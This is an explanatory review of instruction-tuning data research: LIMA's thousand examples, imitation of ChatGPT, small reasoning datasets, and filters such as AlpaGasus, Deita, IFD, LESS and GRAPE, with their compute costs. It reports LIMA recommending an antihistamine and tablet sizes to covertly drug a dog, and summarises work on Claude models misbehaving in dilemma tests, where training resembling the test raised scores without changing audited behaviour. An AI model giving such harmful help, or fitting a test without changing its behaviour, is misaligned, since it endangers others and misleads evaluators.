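Zhou and colleagues trained with the ordinary next-token loss for 15 passes over the data, without RL. Perplexity on held-out text got worse during training while the answers got better, much as Ouyang and colleagues had seen with InstructGPT. So they ignored perplexity and chose a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth passes by reading its answers to 50 held-out prompts.

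Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other chat models on 300 new prompts, and could call a pair equal.

| Compared with | LIMA better or equal | Other model better |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |

The middle column counts ties in LIMA's favour, and LIMA won outright against the best model much less often. As the judge, GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. Still, text-davinci-003 had gone through RL on human preferences, while LIMA was fine-tuned on a thousand examples.

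The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found 25 excellent, 19 adequate and 6 that failed to follow the prompt. LIMA was weaker where it had the least training data. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog without leaving signs, it recommended an antihistamine and gave the tablet sizes.

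LIMA's training examples also included no multi-turn conversations, and 15 of its 42 replies failed in ten test conversations. After the team added 30 example conversations and retrained the model, 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples were probably too few to teach the model how to hold a conversation from scratch.

Zhou and colleagues drew the superficial alignment hypothesis from results like this. They proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If that is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

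*Llama 2* (2023) applied similar reasoning to a model for public release. Meta's team set aside millions of examples from outside datasets, paid for better ones of its own and stopped at 27,540 annotations. The team had found that tens of thousands of good examples were enough to start RL from, and it moved the annotators to comparing responses for RL. Preparing a model for RL is a lower bar than LIMA's, yet Meta used 27 times as many examples. Both decisions date from 2023, when people judged chat models mainly by whether they liked the answers to everyday requests.

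### What the LIMA ablations varied

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples each, models trained on filtered Stack Exchange data scored half a point higher than models trained on unfiltered data, which the researchers attributed to quality. They also scored higher than models trained on wikiHow, which has good answers but only "how to" prompts, and the researchers attributed this difference to diversity. Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold made no difference.

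The quality result is less clear than it looks because Zhou and colleagues' filter selected for votes, length and an impersonal tone, so the better set differed from the worse one in all three. Nobody checked whether the better set's answers were more often correct. The diversity result has a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in more than diversity.

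The result about quantity applies to adding more text of the same kind from the same websites. Helpfulness grades from ChatGPT would also not have measured much of what extra data might teach, such as how to solve harder mathematics problems.

### Style without ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month as LIMA, showed how much good ratings can depend on style. The researchers collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, and tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on them. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

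The models had learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the tuned model 81%. Two answers from ChatGPT agreed 83% of the time. GPT-4 rated nearly all of the tuned model's answers as authoritative in tone, up from 57% before tuning. In one example, the tuned model explained a reinforcement learning technique in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but almost everything it said was false.

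On tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the tuned models did no better than the untuned ones, and sometimes did worse. Gudibande and colleagues also tried a second dataset, of 6,000 short factual questions that resembled one of the tests, Natural Questions. These are the percentages of that test's questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | Before tuning | After broad ChatGPT data | After questions like the test |
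|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

The drop in the third column may reflect how the models phrase their answers rather than lost knowledge. The test counts only exact matches, so a chatty paragraph can contain the right name and still score zero. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training data and this kind of test. The gain in the last column may also come from phrasing, since 6,000 questions cover few of the facts on the test but teach a model to reply in a few words.

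Gudibande and colleagues' findings are consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, since larger base models steadily improved the results while more imitation data did not. But they also found that crowd workers without expertise or much time could miss errors in a confident answer, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern. This weakens LIMA's main evidence, which came from the same sort of workers. LIMA's ratings show that 1,000 examples can produce answers that look good to a hurried reader, but they are much weaker evidence that the answers are right.

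### Choosing the longest answers

Zhao and colleagues tested the value of careful selection by replacing it with a rule that needs no judgement. They kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, a Llama-2-7B model trained on these examples beat one trained on LIMA's data 46.3% of the time, lost 28.3% of the time, and tied in the rest. It also beat models trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples and on the 1,000 that GPT-3.5 had rated highest, a selection method called AlpaGasus.

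The two selection methods picked few of the same examples. GPT-3.5 had scored most of the longest examples 3.5 out of 5, below AlpaGasus's cutoff of 4.5.

Zhao and colleagues found that the models trained on LIMA and on the longest examples wrote answers of about the same length. GPT-4's known bias towards long answers therefore can't explain why it preferred the longest-examples model to the LIMA one, although it may explain part of the win over the model trained on all of Alpaca, which wrote less. People also preferred the longest-examples model to the full-Alpaca one in 71% of 425 comparisons. The researchers had told them to disregard length, but that is hard to do. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the longest examples no longer beat LIMA unless GPT-3.5 had rewritten them.

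Long responses may be useful because every response token is a target in the loss, so 1,000 long answers give the model many more predictions to learn from than 1,000 short ones. Comparing datasets by number of examples hides this difference. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) controlled for it in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*. They ranked examples by four measures, split each ranking into three groups with equal token counts, and trained Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on each group.

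The length of the response divided by the length of the prompt predicted low perplexity on held-out examples better than any other measure, including how closely the response matched the prompt in meaning. Much of the closeness measure's apparent predictive value disappeared when the team removed examples with relatively long responses, whereas removing the closest matches hardly affected the predictive value of the length ratio. However, a group with a higher ratio has more response tokens within the same total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of better examples from that of more training signal. The scores from an LLM judge also overlapped heavily between groups, and the team did only one run per group. LIMA's results are another reason not to rely on perplexity alone.

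Accuracy still matters. Alpaca's longest answers came from a fairly capable OpenAI model, and choosing the longest answers from a pool of long, wrong ones would select the worst of them. But LIMA's result evidently did not depend on its careful curation.

### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025 two teams applied the idea to mathematical reasoning, which most researchers had expected to require a hundred thousand examples or more. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, so the new examples added to that earlier training.

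Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,000 difficult questions and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer to each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining 24,500 by repeatedly picking a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long reasoning. The table compares this set with others from the same pool. MATH500 consists of competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

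| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 selected by all criteria | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The selected set did about as well as the whole pool with 7 GPU-hours of training instead of 394. AIME has only 30 problems, so a few answers can change the score a lot. The model trained on the selected set solved four more problems than the one trained on the random set and one fewer than the one trained on the full pool. The team estimates that the true effect of using all 59,000 examples on AIME could be anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20, so the result is consistent with either no benefit from more data or a substantial one.

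An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the 1,000 examples correct, so accuracy was not what set them apart. The team deliberately kept the wrong answers because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. This might work because the loss covers every token in a solution, and far more of those tokens set up the problem, try an approach and check it than state the final answer.

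Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, selected more aggressively, keeping 817 problems out of tens of millions. They chose problems that even strong reasoning models usually failed, gathered solutions from people and several models, discarded the incorrect ones, and picked from the rest for clear structure and frequent checking. Tuning on this set raised the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 57.1%, while tuning the original model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath lowered its score to 6.5%.

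That contrast became LIMO's best-known result, but the two datasets differ in much more than size. NuminaMath's solutions are ordinary worked answers, while LIMO's are long and include frequent checks of their own steps. The fairer comparison is with training on 114,000 examples whose solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, which gave 50.2%.

In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues held the number of examples at 500 and sorted solutions to the same problems into five levels by how well they were organised, explained and checked. Models trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH500 than models trained on the worst. This is good evidence that the quality of the solutions matters, though better solutions also led the models to write longer answers, so answer length again changed along with quality.

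The other experiment varied the problems and took all the solutions from DeepSeek-R1. With 500 randomly chosen past AIME problems, the model reached 51.5%, about 16 points better than with easier problems. Most of LIMO's improvement was therefore possible with hard problems similar to those on the test and a capable teacher model, without searching tens of millions of problems or reading any solutions.

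The result also depended on the model's pretraining. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5, an earlier model of the same size pretrained on less and poorer mathematical text, on LIMO's data, and it scored 10.0% on AIME. They conclude that the examples bring out reasoning that a model has already acquired. This extends the superficial alignment hypothesis from response style to mathematics, and the Qwen1.5 result is the best support for it in either paper.

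### The same recipes with more data

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning kept improving well beyond a thousand examples, with scores rising as the data grew from 316 examples to 31,600 and the recipe stayed constant. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on data for mathematics, code and science, mostly with 31,600 examples and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their final set of 1.2 million examples gave better results than LIMO or an improved version of the s1 data when they trained the same model on each. The table shows their successive datasets, starting with one they inherited.

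| Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 27.4 | 31.8 |
| 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 38.8 | 44.1 |
| 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 56.3 | 47.0 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 64.5 | 53.7 |

Dataset size explains only part of the difference in scores. The last two datasets are nearly equal in size, but the later one scored almost 15 points higher on AIME 2025 because the team had found better questions and a better teacher model. Surprisingly, the best teacher scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several of the tests.

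Guha and colleagues also tried to filter out bad answers, but no method gave a significant improvement. On mathematics, a model trained on the full set of answers scored 65.6, compared with 64.8 for a random half and 61.4 for the half selected by GPT verification. Choosing the right questions did help. Having the teacher model answer each question 16 times worked about as well as finding new questions, so a larger dataset does not necessarily need more varied questions.

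These results are compatible with s1 and LIMO, which used a model more than four times as large. That model probably had more ability for fine-tuning to bring out. More data may help a model of that size too. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a DeepSeek model of the same size that learned from 800,000 examples, also by SFT alone, and scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% for theirs. The DeepSeek model also had a different teacher, and they leave open whether 1,000 examples could match its score.

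### What the examples teach

Two sets of good examples can teach different things. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a test that put them in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on scenarios much like the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits of the model's behaviour. Training the model to advise people about their own dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test almost to zero, although the test put the model itself in the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

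A reviewer checking responses one at a time could have approved both datasets. They probably had different effects because good advice has to include reasons, which apply to many situations, while a model can fit examples close to the test by learning what to do in that kind of situation. Similarly, every answer in the card-game experiments was correct, but the model still learned to ignore the rule.

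The content of the examples matters for ordinary skills too. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared Llama 3 8B models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The models trained on a single task did far better on that task. So learning an assistant's style had not brought out all of the model's mathematical ability.

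The model may already have had the mathematical ability and needed the right thousand examples to use it, as a defender of the hypothesis could argue. But if any skill that appears after brief training counts as one the model already had, the hypothesis is hard to refute. It is easier to test when it predicts where brief training will fail, as LIMO did with Qwen1.5.

### Where small sets are enough

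Small sets work best for behaviour that nearly every example demonstrates, such as answering the request, keeping to one tone and stopping at the end. LIMA's 30 conversations are one instance. In another, Zhou and colleagues added six examples with prescribed layouts, and the model could then write a marketing plan under five given headings, though none of the six was a marketing plan. The response-tuning experiments, which left out the instructions, also fit this pattern. Small sets can also get a model to use an approach it has already learned, as s1 and LIMO did with long reasoning, provided its pretraining covered the subject.

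Performance in mathematics and programming continues to improve with more data after that switch, at least up to the roughly one million examples that Guha and colleagues tried. Each type of problem has its own methods, and a thousand examples cover few of them. Responding safely to malicious requests probably also requires more than LIMA's 13 refusals, because such requests take many forms.

There is less evidence on languages. LIMO's training data had no problems in Chinese, yet it raised Qwen's score on China's graduate entrance examination from 48.2% to 73.4%, presumably because Qwen already knew Chinese well. However, Li and colleagues' results on Swahili, Yoruba and five other languages suggest that a model still has to learn a language during SFT if it was rare in pretraining, and a thousand examples contain only a small part of any language's vocabulary.

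## How filters score examples and what the scores measure

People can check a thousand examples by hand, but for pools of several hundred thousand, developers use a program that scores each example and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The main filters compute very different scores, and each is based on a different assumption about what makes an example good.

### Grades from a language model

The most direct way to filter is to have an LLM grade each example. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA on them with Alpaca's original settings. The method assumes that ChatGPT can tell whether a response is accurate by reading it.

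GPT-4 preferred the filtered model's answers to Alpaca's on all four sets of test prompts. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, and the filtered model won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. But it scored 46.1 on MMLU, an exam of academic questions, compared with 47.9 for the model trained on all the data. The 7-billion-parameter version also lost about two points.

The grades were also coarse. ChatGPT gave about 30,000 of the examples a 4, so lowering the cutoff by half a point enlarged the training set from 9,000 to 39,000. The model trained on the 39,000 was about as good as the original Alpaca.

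Chen and colleagues then compared the smaller models skill by skill. The model trained on filtered data did at least as well as Alpaca on 22 of 29 skills, but it had no advantage on the other seven, which included coding. To find out why, they searched the pool for the names of programming languages and found 718 coding examples. The filter had kept only 85 of these, removing 88% of the coding examples compared with 82% of the whole pool. They concluded that a filter should keep a balance between subjects.

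The judge's strictness about code explains only a small part of this loss. If the filter had kept coding examples at its average rate, it would have kept about 127, or 42 more than it did. The evidence that coding got worse is weak, because the skill comparison used 218 prompts for 29 skills. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the filtered model scored slightly higher than Alpaca (12.2 versus 11.7).

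### Revising weak examples

In *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) cite the coding result as a reason to repair weak examples instead of discarding them. Working with Huawei, they had 17 language experts spend 129 person-days examining about 4,900 Alpaca examples and revising 2,301 of them. The team then trained ChatGLM2, a 6-billion-parameter chat model, on the most heavily edited 30% of these revisions and used it to revise the whole dataset.

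After revision, 79% of the examples met AlpaGasus's standard, up from 18%. PandaLM, a small LLM judge, compared each model's answers with reference answers on 150 test prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the model tuned on the revised data had a win rate of 67.7%, compared with 49.7% for AlpaGasus and 48.0% for Alpaca.

Adding explanation or detail was the experts' most common change, and the main one in 44% of the responses they revised. Correcting facts or calculations was the main change in only 7%. CoachLM lengthened the average response from 44 words to 143.

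The choice of reviser mattered a great deal. With plain LLaMA trained on all the experts' revisions, the final model's win rate was 49.3%, barely above Alpaca's. With ChatGLM2 trained on the same revisions, it was 56.7%. ChatGLM2 had already gone through RL, so much of the gain probably came from its existing writing ability. Revision can also make an error worse. In one case an evaluator described, CoachLM kept an invented fact and expanded on it.

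### Complexity, quality and diversity

Chatbots that score examples one at a time tend to give most of them similar scores. Deita, a method that Liu, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023), gets finer distinctions by having ChatGPT compare several versions of the same example. The team took 2,000 Alpaca instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite each one five times, making it more complex each time, such as by adding constraints or reasoning steps. ChatGPT then scored all six versions together. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict these scores, so it could score a large pool without further calls to ChatGPT.

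A second LLaMA model learned to score responses in the same way, from versions that ChatGPT had made progressively more helpful, detailed and creative. Deita's quality score therefore measures how far a response has the features ChatGPT adds when asked to improve one.

Deita multiplies each example's complexity score by its quality score. An example with complexity 5 and quality 2 would get 10, and an example with 4 for both would get 16, so a hard question with a poor answer ranks low. The program then goes down the ranking, skipping any example too similar to one it has already chosen. It measures similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Without this step, it could choose many near-copies of one good example.

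Deita selected 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 to train a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. WizardLM, a chat model built on the same LLaMA, scored 6.35 after training on 70,000 examples, and Vicuna, another, scored 6.39 after training on 125,000. Training on just 3,000 of Deita's selected examples was enough to match training on the full pool, and scores eventually fell as the training set grew.

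### The instruction-following difficulty score

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, use the loss of the model they want to train instead of a judge. They first train the model briefly on 1,000 varied examples, so that it knows roughly how to follow instructions. They then compute the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) of every example in the pool:

IFD = (average loss on the answer, given the instruction) / (average loss on the answer alone)

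Dividing by the second loss is meant to remove the difficulty of the answer's own wording. A passage full of rare names has a high loss with or without an instruction. Some made-up values show how the score behaves:

| Loss given the instruction | Loss on the answer alone | IFD | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.10 | The instruction nearly determined the answer |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 | The instruction helped a good deal |
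| 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.95 | The instruction hardly helped |
| 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.10 | The instruction made the answer less likely |

The filter discards examples that score above 1, on the assumption that their answers don't match their instructions. Of the rest, it keeps those with the highest scores, which are the ones closest to the cutoff.

An IFD score near 1 may mean that the model has not yet learned to use the instruction, which is the case the filter is meant to find. It may also mean that the answer fits the instruction poorly, that the request is so open that many different answers would do, or that the answer is long. Suppose an instruction lowers the total loss on an answer by 20, mostly in the opening words, after which the answer's own text is enough to predict the rest. If the answer has 25 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, the total falls from 50 to 30 and the IFD is 0.6. If it has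 250 tokens with the same average loss, the total falls from 500 to 480 and the IFD is 0.96.

The examples selected from Alpaca fit this account. The most common requests in the top-scoring 5% of examples were to write or generate a story, while those in the bottom 5% were to rewrite or edit a sentence. In these editing requests, most of the answer already appears in the instruction.

A score above 1 doesn't always indicate a mismatch either. If a model strongly predicts Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, including the question could make "Dodoma" less likely than it is alone. The filter would then discard a correct example that contradicts the model's mistake.

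LLaMA 7B was tuned on the 5% of the Alpaca dataset with the highest IFD scores and compared with the original Alpaca model. Human raters preferred its answers on 49 of 100 prompts and Alpaca's on 26, but it scored lower on MMLU, at 36.5 against 41.7. Low-IFD examples gave the worst results of any selection tested. Choosing examples by the highest loss on the answer given the instruction, without dividing by the loss on the answer alone, also gave a worse model than Alpaca.

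*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) changes the formula to divide perplexities instead of losses, which turns the 0.60 in the table into e^(1.2−2.0), or 0.45. This can change how examples rank. An example with losses of 0.4 and 1.0 has an IFD of 0.40 by the original formula and 0.55 by the new one, so it moves from below the example in the table to above it. Two papers that both report selecting data by IFD may therefore have chosen different examples.

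### Similarity to a target and gradient influence

These filters all score examples without regard to the model's intended use. A developer who has a few examples of a target task can use a simple filter to find training examples that resemble them. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested three such filters in *LESS*. BM25 compares words, DSIR compares short sequences of words, and RDS compares the model's internal representations of the texts. Their own method, also called LESS, estimates how much training on each example would reduce the loss on the target task.

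The estimate comes from a standard approximation. Let z be a training example, z′ a target example and η the learning rate. One training step on z changes the loss on z′ by about

−η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If both examples push the model's weights in the same direction, the product is positive and the target loss falls. If they push in opposite directions, it rises.

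Without adjustment, this formula favours short answers. An example's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, which tends to be smaller for longer answers because the token gradients partly cancel. Suppose the model has only two weights and the target's gradient is (3, 4). A short answer with gradient (4, −1) has a dot product of 8 with the target's gradient, while a long answer with gradient (0.3, 0.4) has a dot product of only 2.5, even though its gradient points in exactly the same direction as the target's. LESS divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives the short answer a score of 0.39 and the long one a score of 1.

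To apply this to real models, Xia and colleagues first train a small set of added weights on a random 5% of the pool, saving a copy after each of four passes. For each copy, they compute the gradient of every example in the pool, adjust it for the training optimiser, and compress it to 8,192 numbers. They then keep the 5% of examples whose gradients best match the target gradients. When they skipped the initial training and used gradients from the base model, the selected data was hardly better than a random sample.

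The pool contained about 270,000 examples. The three targets were MMLU, TydiQA, which asks questions about a passage in nine languages, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These are the scores of Llama-2-7B after training on 5% of the pool, with the full pool for comparison:

| Selection | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| BM25 (words) | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
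| DSIR (word sequences) | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| RDS (representations) | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS (gradients) | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Full pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

Scores in the LESS runs usually varied by less than a point across three random seeds. Training on the 5% of the data that LESS selected beat training on the full pool in five of the nine pairings of three models with three targets.

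One case suggests that resemblance worked poorly because sharing a language or subject with the target was less useful than sharing its task. For a Bengali question about a passage, BM25 and RDS chose Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS chose an English example that also asked a question about a passage.

LESS scores each example separately, so a duplicate of a high-scoring example ranks just as highly, even though it adds little. It also selects examples to lower the loss on reference answers, and a lower loss doesn't always mean better answers.

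### How much of a score is length

Liu and colleagues tested individual scores before combining them into Deita. For each score, they trained the same LLaMA model on the 6,000 top-ranked examples from two pools. The weaker pool held 100,000 examples from Alpaca, FLAN and two datasets written by people. The table gives MT-Bench results for some of the scores, including InsTag, which counts the topics and intentions that a tagging model finds in an instruction.

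| Examples kept | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest response perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Most InsTag tags | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Highest Deita complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Longest response | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest Deita quality | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Deita's quality scorer, which was trained on ChatGPT's comparisons, worked better than ranking responses by length on the stronger pool, where most responses were already fairly long. On the weaker pool, the two methods worked about equally well.

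Selecting for high perplexity worked badly because it mostly picked very short responses, which have little earlier text to make their words predictable. IFD also scored very low, though it had worked well on Alpaca alone, so a filter that works on one pool can fail badly on another. This failure is harder to explain. The weaker pool may have contained more poorly matched answers with IFD scores near 1, but the team did not test this.

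Necula and colleagues found that response length divided by prompt length was the best predictor across 48 training runs. It did better than the example's total length, the rarity of the response's words, and how closely the response matched the prompt in meaning.

When the team ranked examples by matching meaning and trained on each third, the middle third did best on FLAN, apparently because it held 49% of the examples with the highest length ratios. On Natural Instructions, another collection of research tasks, the top third held 49% of the high-ratio examples, which made matching look like a better measure than it was.

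However, even the high-ratio responses were short. In the high-ratio third of Natural Instructions, the median response had 9 tokens, compared with 1 in the rest of the data. On FLAN, the medians were 24.5 and 3. The measure mainly separated sentences from one-word labels such as "positive". Judging by the medians, the high-ratio examples also had at least ten times as many response tokens for the same amount of text. The finding is therefore a good reason not to fill a dataset with one-word answers, but it is weak evidence about whether a 500-word answer is better than a 200-word one.

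### Hard examples and likely ones

The IFD filter keeps examples that are hard for the model, but other evidence supports choosing text to which the model assigns a high probability. For *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each base model on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. For many of the models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model led to larger gains. Perplexity predicted these gains better than average text length or similarity in meaning to the test did.

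This correlation is across ten whole datasets, so it doesn't show that choosing the low-perplexity examples within one dataset would help. The datasets differ in more than perplexity. Alpaca helped on most tests and FLAN hurt on most, but FLAN's short answers to research tasks also differ from Alpaca's in style and length.

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, come closer to a controlled test by keeping the instructions fixed. Their method, GRAPE, gathers several responses to each instruction and keeps the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability. In the first experiment, they collected solutions to mathematics, coding and logic problems from several models and removed those with wrong answers. Choosing among these solutions with GRAPE helped Llama 3.1 8B more than using those from the strongest model in the group, Llama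 3.1 405B. The 8B model averaged 41.5 on a set of benchmarks after training on GRAPE's choices, 38.8 after training on the 405B model's solutions, and 36.8 after training on the original dataset.

They then applied GRAPE to 350,000 general instructions that had at least two responses in existing datasets. The same Llama model averaged 35.9 when trained on the most probable responses and 32.8 when trained on random ones. It apparently averaged 30.8 when trained on the least probable responses, although the paper's table labels that row "Highest".

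These findings conflict with IFD less than they seem to. IFD compares different instructions, while GRAPE compares responses to one instruction, so a developer could choose hard instructions and then take the most probable response to each. A high IFD also doesn't require an unlikely answer. A story in plain language might have a loss of 1.0 alone and 0.95 with its instruction, for an IFD of 0.95. An answer with an obscure fact might have losses of 4.0 and 2.0, for an IFD of 0.5. Both an IFD filter and a filter for likely text would rank the story higher. Models got worse when researchers selected directly for unlikely responses, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did using high loss and Liu, Zeng and colleagues did using high perplexity.

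The most probable text is not always the best training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on solutions sampled from an already tuned copy of itself, its average score fell from 36.8 to 29.4, which they attribute to a loss of variety in the solutions. A response that the model already predicts perfectly also produces almost no gradient, so training on it changes the model little. Gekhman and colleagues also found that training on facts the model sometimes got right gave better results than training on facts it consistently got right.

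GRAPE's results suggest that an example's quality depends partly on the model being trained, because the most suitable response to an instruction varies between models. Harada and colleagues likewise found that two datasets could complement each other in one model and conflict in another.

But the choice of model matters less for some scores. Li and colleagues cite follow-up work in which small and large models gave consistent IFD scores, and *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) uses the very small GPT-2 to compute them. LESS also worked when the model used to select the data was different from the one trained on it. On TydiQA, Llama-2-13B scored 57.5 with data selected using Llama-2-7B and 54.6 with data selected using Llama-2-13B itself. These scores presumably depend largely on features that any model would detect, such as a long answer or the type of task.

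A more recent score measures how much each example helps a model with other examples. Han and Huang put a candidate in the prompt as a worked example and measure how far it lowers the IFD of several related but varied problems, giving more weight to the less similar ones. They selected 10% of a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4 and trained Llama 3.1 8B on that subset. When an LLM judge compared this model with one trained on the full dataset, its wins exceeded its losses by 21.5% of the prompts. The margin was 19.8% for data selected by IFD. On WizardLM's data, IFD did slightly better, with a margin of 18.6% against 16.9%.

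The two scores led to similar results but favoured different examples. In the version of Alpaca that Han and Huang tested, 10.1% of the examples in the top tenth by IFD were also in the top tenth by this kind of influence, and chance would give 10%. Over the full rankings the correlation was positive, at 0.39, although the paper's abstract calls it negative. Han and Huang measured the overlap before weighting the scores and removing similar examples, so it doesn't exactly describe the two training sets. Still, it suggests that a pool can contain several quite different subsets that produce about equally good models, and that a filter's success is weak evidence that it picked the best examples.

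## Filters against random selection, with compute counted

Most comparisons of filters use the same number of training examples for the filtered model and the random baseline, and leave out the compute used for scoring. But a developer with a fixed amount of compute can either score the whole pool and train on a small part of it, or train on a larger part picked at random. A filter is worth using only if it beats a random baseline that has the same total compute.

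### What scoring costs

When a model with N parameters processes a token, it uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so processing D tokens takes about 2ND FLOPs. Computing the gradient takes about another 4ND, so training takes about 6ND. A filter that uses the loss or perplexity of each example takes about 2ND, because it only has to run the model over the pool. A filter that uses gradients takes about 6ND, as much as training on the pool.

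Suppose a developer has a 7-billion-parameter model and a pool of a million examples of 500 tokens each, and wants to train for one pass on 10% of them. The last column shows how much of the pool the developer could train on with the same total compute if the examples were chosen at random.

| How the developer picks the 10% | Scoring (FLOPs) | Training (FLOPs) | Equal-compute random set |
|---|---|---|---|
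| At random | 0 | 2.1 × 10^18 | 10% |
| Perplexity, 125-million-parameter scorer | 0.125 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^18 | 10.6% |
| Perplexity, 7-billion-parameter scorer | 7 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^18 | 43% |
| Gradients, 7-billion-parameter scorer | 21 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^18 | 110% |

Scoring takes a lot of compute because the filter has to process all million examples, including the 900,000 it rejects. If the 7-billion-parameter model computes the perplexities, the fair comparison is between training on the selected 10% and training on a random 43%, which uses the same total compute. Gradient scoring takes as much compute as a full pass of training, so the developer could instead train on every example and have compute left over. The small scorer adds only about 6% to the compute used for training.

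More generally, suppose the scorer has n parameters and reads the pool once, and the developer keeps a share f of the pool and trains on it for E passes. The total is 2nD + 6NfDE. Dividing by 6NDE, the cost of training on the whole pool for E passes, gives the share that random choice could use:

f + n / (3NE)

Scoring therefore takes a smaller share of the compute when the scorer is small, the trained model is large or training lasts for several passes over the data. With three passes, the random set that uses the same compute as the perplexity example shrinks from 43% to 21% of the full data. IFD also requires processing each answer without its instruction, so it can take up to twice as much compute as perplexity.

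### One budget for scoring and training

Yin and Rush (2024) put this comparison at the centre of *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*. Researchers usually state the selection problem with a limit on the number of examples. Yin and Rush instead limited the total compute:

C_train(S) + Σ_x C_score(x) ≤ K

S is the set the filter keeps, x runs over every example in the pool, and K is the number of FLOPs available.

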